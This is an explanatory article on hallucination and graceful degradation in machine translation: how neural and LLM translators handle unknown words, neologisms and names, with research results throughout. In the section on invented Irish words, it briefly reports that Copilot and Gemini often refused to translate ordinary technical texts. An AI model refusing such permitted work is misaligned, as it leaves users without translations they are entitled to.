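# Hallucination and graceful degradation in machine translation: what systems do with input they do not recognise

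## What does it mean for a translation system to fail well or badly?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. We consider two kinds of system here. A neural translation system is a neural network trained only to translate. An LLM translator is a general large language model, like those behind chatbots, instructed to translate. Both handle ordinary prose in widely written languages well, but both eventually receive input they cannot interpret, such as a word coined last month, a nickname, an idiom, a garbled transcript, or text in a language with little training data.

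When a translation system does not recognise its input, it may produce a sound sentence with one small gap, or fluent text about something else entirely. The second is an extreme case of what researchers call hallucination, which is translation output with content that has no basis in the source text. The better outcome is called graceful degradation, a term borrowed from engineering. In translation, it means that quality falls in proportion to the difficulty of the input, and that the user can see the failure.

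### How the systems write a translation

A neural translation system usually has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and the decoder writes the translation from them, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the system picks a special token that marks the end. (Many systems keep several candidate sentences going at once and choose among them when they are complete.)

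In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) write the probability of the next token, y_t, as p(y_t | x_1…x_S, y_1…y_{t−1}), where the x's are the source tokens and the earlier y's are the translation so far. Every token after the first therefore depends on both the source and the decoder's own unfinished translation.

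Voita and colleagues measured how much the source and the translation so far each contribute to a model's next token. Their method starts from a prediction and divides the credit for it backwards through the network, so that the shares of all source and target tokens add up to one. For the first token, the source has the whole share because there are no target tokens yet. In their English–French model, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, the source's share then fell as the translation grew. They had expected this, because late in a sentence the model is less uncertain about which source words to use and has more of its own text to stay consistent with. The decline is therefore a normal part of translating, but it also means that the decoder can still draw on the text it has already produced when the source is unintelligible.

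An LLM translator typically has no separate encoder. The instruction, the source text and the output so far form one sequence, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that, as in dedicated systems, the model relies more on what it has already written as the output gets longer. No special mechanism enforces the instruction. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, argue that next-token prediction can override it, and that this produces kinds of failure that older accounts of translation errors did not cover.

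Neither procedure checks whether the system has understood the input. Even when the input is nonsense, some token in the vocabulary is still the most probable next one.

### Adequacy and fluency

People who evaluate translations have distinguished fluency from adequacy since at least 1966. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, define fluency as the grammatical correctness and naturalness of the translation, and adequacy as how well it conveys the meaning of the source. Fluency does not depend on the source. When they trained an automatic fluency scorer, they gave it only the translation. Judging adequacy requires both texts, so a user who knows only the target language can tell whether a translation is fluent but not whether it conveys the source's meaning, which is what they most need to know.

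Fluency is unreliable even as a rough sign of adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues compared competing systems two at a time on five sets of translations in which human annotators had marked every error and its severity. In 26 to 33 per cent of the pairs, the more adequate system was the less fluent one.

Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, found a similar pattern in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 source languages. More fluent paragraphs tended to be less faithful, both in human translations and in Google Translate's. The relation was weaker and often not statistically significant for TranslateGemma, a translator built on a language model. Both measures are automatic, and "fluent" means resembling prose originally written in the target language, so the finding concerns a trade-off among broadly competent translations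 and has no direct bearing on hallucination. But it is evidence against the intuition that a translation that reads well is probably accurate.

### One unknown word, five responses

Suppose a German neighbour leaves a note. The sentence and all the outputs below are constructed, and *Frumsel* is an invented word.

> Bitte bringen Sie den Frumsel ins Haus, bevor es regnet.

The rest of the sentence is basic German and means "please bring the *something* into the house before it rains." The grammar shows that *Frumsel* is a masculine noun, and the meaning suggests an object that one person can carry and that rain might spoil. A system could respond in any of these ways.

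| Response | Constructed English output | What a reader of English can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Please bring the Frumsel into the house before it rains. | An unfamiliar word, and where it stands |
| Omit | Please come into the house before it rains. | Nothing |
| Guess | Please bring the parasol into the house before it rains. | Nothing |
| Invent | The house has a large garden and is close to the beach. | That it makes an odd note, perhaps |
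| Signal | Please bring the [unknown word: "Frumsel"] into the house before it rains. | The gap, and the reason for it |

The copied word leaves the English reader in roughly the same position as a German reader who has never heard of a Frumsel. Copying is slightly ambiguous because a system also copies words it takes for names, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the item. The omission is worse than it looks because dropping the noun also removes the request, so the reader goes indoors and leaves the Frumsel outside to get wet.

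The guess might be right. A parasol fits everything the sentence reveals, and a good human translator might try it too, probably with a question mark. Without the question mark, a correct guess looks the same as a wrong one. Signalling means marking the guess as uncertain. There is no sharp line between signalling and abstention, which means declining to translate all or part of an input and saying so.

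### Where "graceful degradation" comes from

The idea of graceful degradation comes from fault-tolerant computing, where it predates the phrase. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described a military computer that Burroughs had built from interchangeable modules. They had not seriously considered a single-computer design, because the failure of any part would have disabled the whole system. If a module in the D825 failed, the remaining modules kept working, "perhaps at a reduced rate".

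The phrase "graceful degradation" appears, still in quotation marks, in the papers of NASA's *Spaceborne Multiprocessing Seminar* (1966). Three engineers from the contractor Autonetics were comparing computer designs for a crewed Mars mission of about 420 days, with no repair facility along the way. They liked a modular design partly because a failure might then disable only part of the computing capability.

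Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, defined graceful degradation more exactly. A system degrades gracefully if its utility falls gradually as individual components fail. At the other extreme, a brittle system fails completely when any one component fails. They also proposed a measure, log₂V / n, where n is the number of components and V is the number of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of working and broken components that leave the system useful. A brittle system scores 0, and a system that stays useful in any combination scores 1.

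Their example is a lift in which a software component, the dispatcher, normally supplies the next floor to the motor control. If the dispatcher fails, the lift stops at every floor instead. Passengers still reach their floor, but later than usual, and they can tell that something is wrong.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish signalled failures, where the system detects the failure and warns the user, from unsignalled ones. The detector can also fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. They also distinguish silence, where a system delivers nothing, from erratic output, and give "babbling" as an example of the latter.

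In Shelton and Koopman's model, a component can fail only by stopping its output, which other components can detect. They deliberately leave out the harder case of a component that sends "invalid but syntactically correct information". A fluent mistranslation is an example of that case. Translation can borrow the ideal of graceful degradation from fault-tolerant engineering, but this model of it excludes the failure that matters most here.

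For a translation system, then, graceful degradation means first that the loss should be in proportion to the difficulty, so one unknown noun in a ten-word note should lead to the loss of about one noun. This requirement is loose, since difficulty has no natural unit, but it rules out ruining the whole sentence over one word. Second, someone who reads only the target language should be able to see that something is missing, and ideally where.

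A system can meet one condition without the other. The parasol keeps the loss small but hides it. With a blank screen, the failure is obvious, but everything is lost. In the constructed note, only the copy and the signal meet both conditions.

### Types of hallucination

The invented beach house fails both conditions badly, and real systems have produced outputs just as far from their source. The most useful catalogue of such outputs is in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022). They trained a German–English system on several million sentence pairs, ran it on clean text it had not seen, and collected 3,415 translations, mostly ones that automatic detectors had marked as suspicious. Professional translators then judged each one.

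The criterion was detachment from the source. An oscillatory hallucination repeats words or phrases without any basis in the source. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source, either largely (strongly detached) or wholly (fully detached). These are their examples, with the German glossed in plain English:

| Type | German source | Meaning | System output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Ist ein Kompromiss aufgrund des zugrundeliegenden Regelsystems unmöglich, so spricht man von Aporie. | If the underlying rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of an aporia. | Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia. |
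| Strong detachment | Tickets für Busse und die U-Bahn ist zu teuer, vor allem in Stockholm. | Bus and metro tickets cost too much, in Stockholm above all. | The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. |
| Full detachment | Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen. | Move into the rooms, open the windows onto the view, take a deep breath, be amazed. | The staff were very friendly and helpful. |

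Elsewhere in the same data, the system gave the same sentence about friendly staff, word for word, as its translation of a line about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming. It repeated the sentence, with a remark about the clean room, for a line about a two-person camper van.

The translators found 86 oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached outputs. These counts can't be used to estimate how often hallucinations occur, because the sample was deliberately made up of suspicious outputs. But 90 of the 208 detached outputs kept some link to the source, which corrects an earlier assumption. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) had defined a detached hallucination as fluent but completely inadequate.

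The partial cases are also the hardest to recognise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two translators who had the German source agreed at 0.89 on full detachment and 0.86 on oscillation, but only at 0.45 on strong detachment. A reader without the German would find such errors much harder to recognise. The aporia sentence loses nearly everything but looks broken, whereas the Stockholm sentence keeps the city and the theme of transport, so a reader who met it in a travel guide would have little reason to suspect it.

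### Whose definition?

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. In an influential 2018 study, Katherine Lee and colleagues included shortened outputs and source text copied into the translation. Raunak and colleagues excluded both. Guerreiro and colleagues excluded incomplete translations and mistranslated names, the latter because they considered a wrong name a failed attempt to translate something in the source. They granted that such an error can be critical in a commercial system. Their distinction is based on the kind of error, and a mistranslated name may well do more harm than a hallucination.

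Wu and colleagues, writing about LLM translators, define hallucination much more broadly, as any output that departs from the constraints of the source or the instruction. This includes untranslated text, as when a model told to translate a chat message into Chinese only tidied up the English. They make an exception for brand names, which a translator may reasonably leave alone. The definition also includes output in the wrong language, as when a model asked for Japanese wrote Chinese. Their other two categories are repetition and added content. In one example of added content, a speaker had got a TV box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation said they had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

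The choice of definition can change how models compare, even when their outputs stay the same. Of the failures collected from GPT-4o-mini, 69.2 per cent were text in the wrong language, while 68.8 per cent of those from Qwen3-Max were added content. If hallucination is defined only in relation to the source, most of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations no longer count, but most of Qwen3-Max's still do.

From here on, "hallucination" has the narrower sense of content with no basis in the source text. This includes both the Tmall purchase and the friendly staff, so it is slightly broader than the detached and oscillatory types. It does not include mistranslated names, omissions, untranslated text or output in the wrong language, which are referred to by those terms. LLM translators often add things, and "overgeneration" means anything the model adds to a translation, from a helpful note on a pun to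 an invented fact. Only some overgeneration is hallucination.

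## What happens to a word the system has never seen?

A word may be unfamiliar to a translation system because it is newer than the system's training text, or because it is so rare that the text hardly contains it. The system's response depends largely on how it represents words. Changes to that representation since the mid-2010s have generally improved the translation of rare words, but have made the remaining failures harder to see.

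### Copying and the unknown-word symbol

Statistical machine translation, the main approach before neural networks, used a table of words and short phrases. Each entry listed possible translations and their probabilities, which the system had extracted from existing translated text. A word absent from that text had no entry. *Augmenting Statistical Machine Translation with Subword Translation of Out-of-Vocabulary Words* (Liu, May and colleagues, 2018) reports that most statistical systems could not translate such words.

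The simplest options were to drop the word or to copy it unchanged into the translation. *Resolving Out-of-Vocabulary Words with Bilingual Embeddings in Machine Translation* (2016) compared the two in an English–Spanish system, and copying scored better than dropping on every measure of word overlap with a human translation. Many unknown words are names, which often need no translation between languages that share an alphabet. A system that copied unknown words would have left *Frumsel* in the English version of the neighbour's note.

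The first neural systems were a step back in one respect. Scoring every word in the vocabulary at each step takes a lot of computation, so designers typically kept only the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words of each language and replaced the rest with a single symbol meaning "unknown word". In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) give the example of an English sentence about an "ecotax portico" in Pont-de-Buis. The French output, with the symbol written here as "[unknown]", began "Le [unknown] de [unknown] à [unknown]". When they limited the French vocabulary to 40,000 words, the human translations in their test set contained an average of 1.33 words per sentence that the system could not produce.

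Output like this is close to useless, but readers can see that it is unfinished. To fill the gaps, Luong and colleagues first ran a program that matched up the words in each pair of training sentences. They then replaced every unknown French word in the training data with a symbol that recorded the relative position of its English counterpart, up to seven places away in either direction. The network learned to produce these symbols, so a gap in a new translation pointed to a particular source word. A final step looked up that word in a dictionary made from the same matched sentences, and copied it if the dictionary had no entry. The method raised scores by up to 2.8 points on BLEU, which measures how closely the output's wording overlaps with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

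Sometimes the pointer was wrong. In one English sentence, a Mr Mazanga said that Renamo, a Mozambican party, was abandoning the 1992 peace accord. Before the final step, the French had gaps in place of the party's name and the verb. The final step filled in the name correctly, but the other gap pointed to "was" instead of "abandoning". The repair therefore replaced a visible gap with a grammatical but false statement that Renamo *was* the 1992 peace accord.

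Later systems could use attention to find the source word without special training data. Attention is the set of weights that a decoder assigns to the source words at each step, and a heavily weighted word is probably the one it is translating. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Crego, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes software that replaced an unknown word with either the source word that had the most attention or that word's translation from an external dictionary. The software also replaced names, dates and numbers with labelled placeholders before translation and filled them in afterwards. It used the same module to recognise and protect these items as SYSTRAN's older rule-based and statistical engines.

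The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) recommends copying unknown words into the output, partly because then "at least the user can see which words have been left untranslated". The implied alternatives are inserting a placeholder or dropping the word.

### Splitting words into pieces

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, made the symbol for unknown words almost unnecessary. They observed that a competent translator can often translate a new word from its parts, and reasoned that a network whose input and output were fragments of words might learn to do the same. Of 100 rare words in their German training data, 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and 11 were loanwords or words with a transparent prefix or suffix.

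They chose the fragments, or subwords, with an algorithm adapted from data compression:

1. Split every word in the training text into single characters, with a mark for the end of the word.
2. Count all neighbouring pairs and merge the most frequent pair into one unit.
3. Repeat for a set number of merges, typically tens of thousands.

Common words end up as single units, and rare ones stay in pieces. In a toy example with the words *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, the first four merges produce the units *low* and a word-final *er*. The algorithm can then write *lower*, which was not in the list, as *low* plus *er*. On one German test set, a vocabulary of all 1.75 million distinct words in the training data left 1,079 words unknown, while a vocabulary of 63,000 subwords left none.

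The subword systems could also build words they had never seen. Given "health research institutes", the older whole-word system wrote *Forschungsinstitute*, dropping "health", so whole-word systems did not always fail visibly either. The subword systems produced the full German compound. But given "asinine situation", which the human translator rendered as *dumme Situation*, they wrote *Asinin-Situation*, a word that does not exist in German. The old system had copied "asinine", which a German reader would at least have recognised as English.

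The scores for words absent from the training data show the same trade-off. They combine precision (the share of such words in the output that match the human translation) and recall (the share of such words in the human translation that the system produced). From English into German, copying scored 36.8 per cent and the best subword system scored 33.6. Into Russian, where a copied name is in the wrong alphabet, copying scored 6.6 and subwords scored 18.3.

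In the German results, copying unfamiliar words had a precision of 60.6 per cent and a recall of 26.5 per cent. The subword system raised recall slightly, to 29.8 per cent, but its precision was only 38.6 per cent. It attempted more unfamiliar words and got more of them wrong. On words that were merely rare, the subword system was clearly better in both languages. Those words are far more common than unfamiliar ones, which helps explain why the method spread.

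### Fire and drug

The Chinese word for gunpowder, 火药, consists of the characters for "fire" and "drug". The word was rare in the training data for *Look It Up* (Zhong and Chiang, 2020), which used both whole-word and subword systems to translate a sentence meaning "my brother heard that we had made gunpowder".

None of the whole-word systems could translate the word. One wrote the unknown-word symbol, which Zhong and Chiang call "arguably" preferable to the other failures. In the subword version, the word was split into its two characters, both very common, and the standard system translated one of them, producing "My brother has heard of the drugs we made." The translation is fluent and believable, but it changes the crime the family is accused of.

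The same happened with the German word *Auslassung* ("omission") in a sentence expressing the hope that one could be corrected. The whole-word system produced "I hope that these [unknown] can be corrected." The subword system, which received the word as *Aus*, *l* and *assung*, produced "I hope that this approval can be corrected." Readers of the first translation can see that a noun is missing and ask for it, but nothing in the second would prompt them to ask.

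These are selected examples, and splitting often works. For *Alternativlösung*, the whole-word system again produced the unknown symbol, while the subword system correctly produced "alternative solution". Subwords also improved overall quality, raising the standard system's score from 28.3 to 33.5 BLEU on the smaller German–English data set. The objection to subwords is therefore narrow. The old symbol marked a word as outside the vocabulary, and the new systems have no equivalent mark for a word whose pieces are in the vocabulary but whose meaning they have not learned.

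Zhong and Chiang tried to supply the missing meaning from a bilingual dictionary. Adding the dictionary to the training text usually made translation worse, and the gunpowder sentence came out as "we had done a fire". They then attached the dictionary definition directly to each rare word in the source sentence, used position information to link the two, and let the network select what to use. That gave "My brother heard that we had done a gunpowder", which is poor English but correctly mentions gunpowder. The method made training and translation two to three times slower, and it works only if the dictionary has the word.

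### New words in translation

LLM translators also read and write subwords, but they have learned from far more text, so a word like *gunpowder* is no longer a problem for them. Neologisms are harder, because even a very large training set may not contain the word or its new meaning.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) introduces NEO-BENCH, a benchmark based on 2,505 English neologisms from about 2020 to 2023. Some name new things ("long covid") and some blend existing words ("doomscrolling"). Others give an old word a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol or diesel cars that occupy charging spots for electric ones. An unknown-word symbol would not have helped with "ice", because the word itself is familiar.

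In a first translation test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translate 100 real sentences containing neologisms into Chinese. The systems got 34 to 47 per cent right, as judged by manual inspection. When the researchers replaced each neologism with an ordinary word that fitted the sentence, accuracy rose to 67 to 73 per cent. The replacements were not exact synonyms, so the two sets of sentences differ slightly in meaning, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

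They sorted the failures into six types. For GPT-4 they also broke the results down by how well the model knew the word, judged from other tasks such as defining it or choosing it to fill a blank. Converted from their percentages into numbers of sentences, the results were:

| Result of GPT-4's translation | Word known | Partly known | Not known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 34 | 8 | 4 | 46 |
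| Unnatural but understandable | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Too literal | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Part of the sentence left out | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistranslated | 13 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Part copied from the English | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Incomprehensible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All sentences | 64 | 23 | 13 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 54 failures were copies, while 29 were mistranslations or omissions, which a Chinese reader is least likely to notice. Literal translations are easier to notice than those but harder than copies. One system turned "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization" into Chinese that meant roughly "the doom rolling in the decline of civilization", which is strange enough to raise a doubt but gives no clue to the meaning. The model copied two of the 13 unknown words and one of the 64 known ones. This might suggest that it copied unknown words more often, but the numbers are too small to rely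 on.

The list also ranks error types by severity, with copying second from the bottom, worse than mistranslation. This makes sense if the aim is a complete Chinese sentence, but a reader who could look up the English word might well prefer a copied word to a mistranslated one.

Automatic scoring did not reliably detect these failures. COMETKiwi, a program that scores a translation without a human reference, scored all the systems highly. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.491, compared with an average of 0.629 for ordinary text in five language pairs.

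### Do models know the new words?

The systems in that test are now well out of date. Most of the newer benchmarks test whether a model understands a recent word, usually by asking for a definition, and don't show how the model would translate it.

*CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese internet expressions, many of which depend on sound or on the shape of characters. The digits 886, for instance, sound like "bye-bye" in Mandarin, and some writers split a character into its visual parts and use the parts as separate characters. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7 per cent of the expressions correctly. GPT-5.1 defined 50.9 per cent, and most models scored below 40. Zhao and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which may have lowered the scores.

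They also found models that could explain an expression but failed to restore the standard phrase behind it. When asked for the original spelling, these models copied the slang form or gave a phrase with the same meaning. This is a gap in linguistic skill, but it is often acceptable in translation, which needs a phrase with the same meaning.

Results in Korean are similar. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 new words recorded in Korean online news since 2020, using four kinds of task. Average scores on most tasks were around 30 to 50 out of 100. Most of the models came out between 2024 and 2026, later than many of the words, so training cutoffs cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues suspect that the words are too infrequent for models to learn them well.

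Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, separated the two explanations by dating each of 4,271 Korean neologisms and comparing it with each model's training cutoff. They also measured how much seeing the word in use helped, which matters for translation because a translator normally meets a word inside a sentence. The figures below are averages for 13 proprietary models.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
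|---|---|---|
| Define the word, given nothing else | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the word that fits a blank, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

One sentence of context nearly triples the score for the newest words but still leaves more than two-thirds of them without a correct definition. The multiple-choice task was much easier, even for words the model could not define. A model can evidently tell what sort of word belongs in a place without knowing what the word means. The earlier guess of "parasol" for *Frumsel* relies on that ability, which is good at producing plausible sentences whether or not they are right.

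Kim and colleagues counted an abstention as a wrong answer. That is reasonable in a test of knowledge, but it gives the same mark to a model that abstains on an unfamiliar word and one that makes up a definition, a difference that matters a lot to users of a translation system.

A score for understanding also cannot replace a score for translation. In the GPT-4 results from 2024, the model produced good translations for 4 of the 13 words it did not interpret correctly, and failed to do so for 30 of the 64 it did. A translation can be good even if it renders the new word vaguely, and a model that interprets the word correctly may still fail to find a Chinese equivalent or mistranslate another part of the sentence.

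### What a dictionary adds

If a model lacks a word, it can be given a definition or look one up. In *Towards the Machine Translation of Scientific Neologisms*, Lerner and Yvon propose giving the model definitions of new scientific terms, since existing translations cannot contain them. In *NeoAMT*, Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a translation model to learn when to search a dictionary.

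Their test measures translation itself, using example sentences for neologisms in 16 languages from the English edition of Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. In one Chinese sentence, the characters 给她爱 literally mean "give her love", but they sound like the letters GTA when read aloud and refer to the video game series. A system that translated the characters one by one would produce a sentence about love instead of the game.

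The model works in a loop. It reasons about the sentence, writes a search query if it wants one, reads the dictionary entries that come back, reasons again and then translates. Miao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for overall quality and for translating the new word correctly. They compared several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on 743 sentences for translation into English:

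| Version | New word matches the reference exactly | Overall quality (0–100, judged by GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.4% | 71.2 |
| Trained to reason, no dictionary | 17.6% | 72.8 |
| Trained to search the dictionary | 22.3% | 78.3 |

Reasoning alone did almost nothing for the new words, as one would expect if the system did not know them. The dictionary helped, although part of the gain came from a training technique that spent more effort on difficult sentences. Without that technique, the exact-match figure was 20.2 per cent. These percentages are low partly because an exact match excludes valid alternatives. When people compared three systems on Chinese–English sentences, they ranked the dictionary version first 85 per cent of the time.

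How the model receives the dictionary entries matters. When Miao and colleagues pasted the search results into the prompt of the untrained model, it translated more of the new words correctly, but its overall quality fell to 69.6, below its score with no dictionary. The entries were meant to keep the model from guessing, but they led it to stop following its instructions and hallucinate entries of its own.

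Even the trained version depends on the search succeeding. In a sample of 100 Chinese–English responses, about 87 per cent of the queries concerned the neologism, and about 77 per cent of the results for those queries contained its definition. The test is also easier than real use in one respect, because the sentences and the dictionary come from the same copy of Wiktionary, so volunteers had already recorded every word tested. A word coined last week would not be there, though a live web search might find it. Because the test used a fixed dictionary, it does not show how much a web search would help or how often it would return something wrong.

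### Invented words in Irish

A system that builds words from fragments can also produce words that do not exist in the target language, as the *Asinin-Situation* showed. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Synthetic Fluency*, using translations from English into Irish, a language with relatively little training text and many word endings.

The study used two science and technology articles and a TED talk on synthetic life, about 24,000 tokens in all. The models are identified in the paper as GPT-4.0 and GPT-4.0 Mini. GPT-4.0 invented 21 words (0.86 per 1,000 tokens), and GPT-4.0 Mini invented 52 (2.14 per 1,000). Most of the invented words were nouns.

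Four of the six verbs GPT-4.0 invented followed the rules of Irish grammar. For "when we first sequenced this genome", it took the Irish noun *sraith* ("series" or "sequence"), softened the first consonant as the past tense requires, and added the correct ending for "we". The result, *shraitheamar*, is the form the verb would take if Irish had it. In another sentence it added an Irish ending to the English verb "tend" and wrote *tendeann*.

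Castilho and colleagues call all of these hallucinations. In the narrower sense used here, *shraitheamar* is not one, because it is an attempt to translate something in the source, and is closer to an unmarked guess. A fluent speaker would notice the word and could perhaps work out its meaning, but a learner could easily take it for real Irish and start using it.

The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose texts with technical vocabulary that was likely to provoke invented words. In a pilot, translations of general news had contained none. The researchers instructed the model to translate every word except named entities and to add no comments. If it left a word in English, they named that word in a second prompt and told the model to translate the whole text again, including that word.

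The instructions forbade copying and signalling, the two responses that would have shown the reader a gap. That was sensible, because the purpose was to collect inventions for study. But 0.86 per 1,000 is not the model's natural rate, since the prompts demanded this behaviour. The selection of systems had a similar effect. The researchers also piloted Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, but dropped them because they were wordy and often refused to translate.

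### Familiar words with new meanings

We can never be quite certain whether a model has already seen a real neologism. Wholly invented words would remove that doubt, because any translation beyond what the context supports would have to be a guess. Kim and colleagues mention two sets of tests built on invented words, WinoDict and CoLLEGe, but these test whether a model can learn a new word, not how it translates one it doesn't know. None of the translation tests described above uses invented words. An experiment with a few hundred words like Frumsel, counting how often each system copied, omitted, guessed, invented or signalled, would be cheap and would answer this section's question more directly than any of the benchmarks.

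The closest study to a test of unseen words gives new meanings to familiar ones. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine models that 150 familiar Mandarin nouns each meant something else, for instance that the word for "programmer" meant "apple". The models then translated sentences into English, some of which suited the usual meaning and some the new one.

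Across all conditions, 75 per cent of the outputs used the new meaning and 19 per cent the usual one. Models followed the new definition more often for rarer words, and more often when the sentence supported it (86 per cent) than when it did not (64 per cent). Within each model family, the larger model followed it more often. One version of the prompt contained an instruction to ignore any newly created rule, followed by the definition. With this prompt, seven of the nine models still used the new meaning in most of their outputs.

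With the dictionary method, a model that readily adopts supplied definitions will benefit from a correct entry for a word it cannot translate, but it will almost as readily adopt a wrong entry for a word it already translates correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the outputs contained both meanings, so an English reader would hardly ever have learned of the conflict.

Even with no new definition in the prompt, an odd sentence could also lead a model to mistranslate a common noun. The models gave the noun its usual translation 86 per cent of the time when the sentence made sense and 71 per cent when it did not.

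Tentative wording helped a little. When Wu, Court and Elsner changed "means" to "may mean", use of the new meaning fell from 75 to 57 per cent. It fell by 25 percentage points where the sentence supported the usual meaning and by 11 where it supported the new one, which suggests that the models had begun to take the context into account instead of just applying the definition.

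## What happens to names and idioms?

Names and idioms often consist of words that a system has seen thousands of times, so the input may not look difficult. However, the combination can have a meaning or an accepted translation that the individual words don't supply. For example, *Il giovane Holden* is the Italian title of J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*, but a system that knows the Italian for "young" can translate it as "The Young Holden". The Chinese word for gunpowder, made of "fire" and "drug", caused a similar problem, though that word was rare.

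### Four ways to treat a name

| Treatment | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | J. D. Salinger (English) | J. D. Salinger (Italian) |
| Transliteration | Толстой (Russian) | Tolstoy (English) |
| Established foreign form | Il giovane Holden (Italian) | The Catcher in the Rye (English) |
| Wrongful literal translation | Il giovane Holden (Italian) | The Young Holden (English) |

Transliteration spells out a name in another script. An established foreign form is the name that speakers of the target language already use, and a translator has to know it, because no rule would produce *The Catcher in the Rye* from *Il giovane Holden*. Literal translation is sometimes right, as when the United Nations becomes *Nazioni Unite* in Italian, so a system can't avoid mistaken literal translations by never translating names.

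The Holden example comes from *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024). A word-for-word translation of an Italian question about the novel gives "What is the plot of *The Young Holden*?" This is good English, and an English reader would probably assume that it referred to a book they hadn't heard of.

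### How often do systems get difficult names right?

To measure this, Conia and colleagues built a test set called XC-Translate. They started from Wikidata, a public database that records the names of people, places and works in many languages. They kept entries whose English name differed by at least half from the French, German, Italian and Spanish names, and from literal English translations of those names. This removed most of the names that a system could get right by copying or translating literally. Each name then went into a short, simple English question, so that the name would be the only hard part, and native speakers translated the questions into ten languages. (The 2024 paper credits human annotators with writing the questions, while a later overview credits GPT-4.)

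The score for names is the percentage of names for which the output contains a version the annotators had accepted. GPT-4 scored 25.3 per cent on average, ranging from 5.4 in Thai to 36.4 in Turkish. NLLB-200, a neural translation system covering about 200 languages, scored 17.9.

These figures are a poor guide to how the systems handle names in general, because the selection left out most of the easy ones. They also don't show how the systems failed, since an English title left unchanged in an Italian sentence and a false Italian title both count as wrong.

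### What a knowledge base adds

Nobody can work out the title *The Catcher in the Rye* from its Italian version, so an obvious remedy is to let the system look it up. Conia and colleagues added a retriever, which represents the sentence and each Wikidata entry as lists of numbers and picks up to three entries closest to the sentence. They trained it partly on entries that share a name but refer to different things. The system then adds each retrieved name and its target-language counterpart to the source text, and also gives the decoder the entry's list of numbers.

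This raised NLLB-200's score from 17.9 to 41.1 per cent, well above GPT-4's. The retriever's first choice was correct 85.9 per cent of the time, so most of the remaining errors must have arisen after retrieval. When the researchers supplied the correct entries themselves, the name score rose by only 11.6 per cent, so the system often failed to use the right name even when it was available.

XC-Translate then became the basis of a competition at SemEval, an annual series in which research teams work on the same language-processing problems. Twenty-five teams submitted final results (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 2*). Some systems received the correct Wikidata entry for the name in each sentence, while others did not.

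SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard* gives the scores by language. One team, UAlberta, entered GPT-4o in both conditions, which makes for a useful comparison:

| Target language | Names correct, prompt only | Names correct, with the right Wikidata entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 57.0% | 89.3% |
| German | 49.6% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 44.0% | 91.7% |
| Chinese (traditional) | 39.0% | 81.2% |
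| Thai | 25.3% | 90.0% |
| Average of all ten languages | 46.7% | 88.1% |

Thai had the worst score without the entry and one of the better scores with it, so GPT-4o could evidently fit a name into a Thai sentence but mostly lacked the correct name.

People who use a translator don't supply database entries, so the systems that weren't given any are the better guide to how translators perform in practice. The best of these, from the SALT team, looked names up in Wikidata before translating and got 77.1 per cent right. Another team also used retrieval, with GPT-4o, but scored 45.3, slightly below UAlberta's plain prompt.

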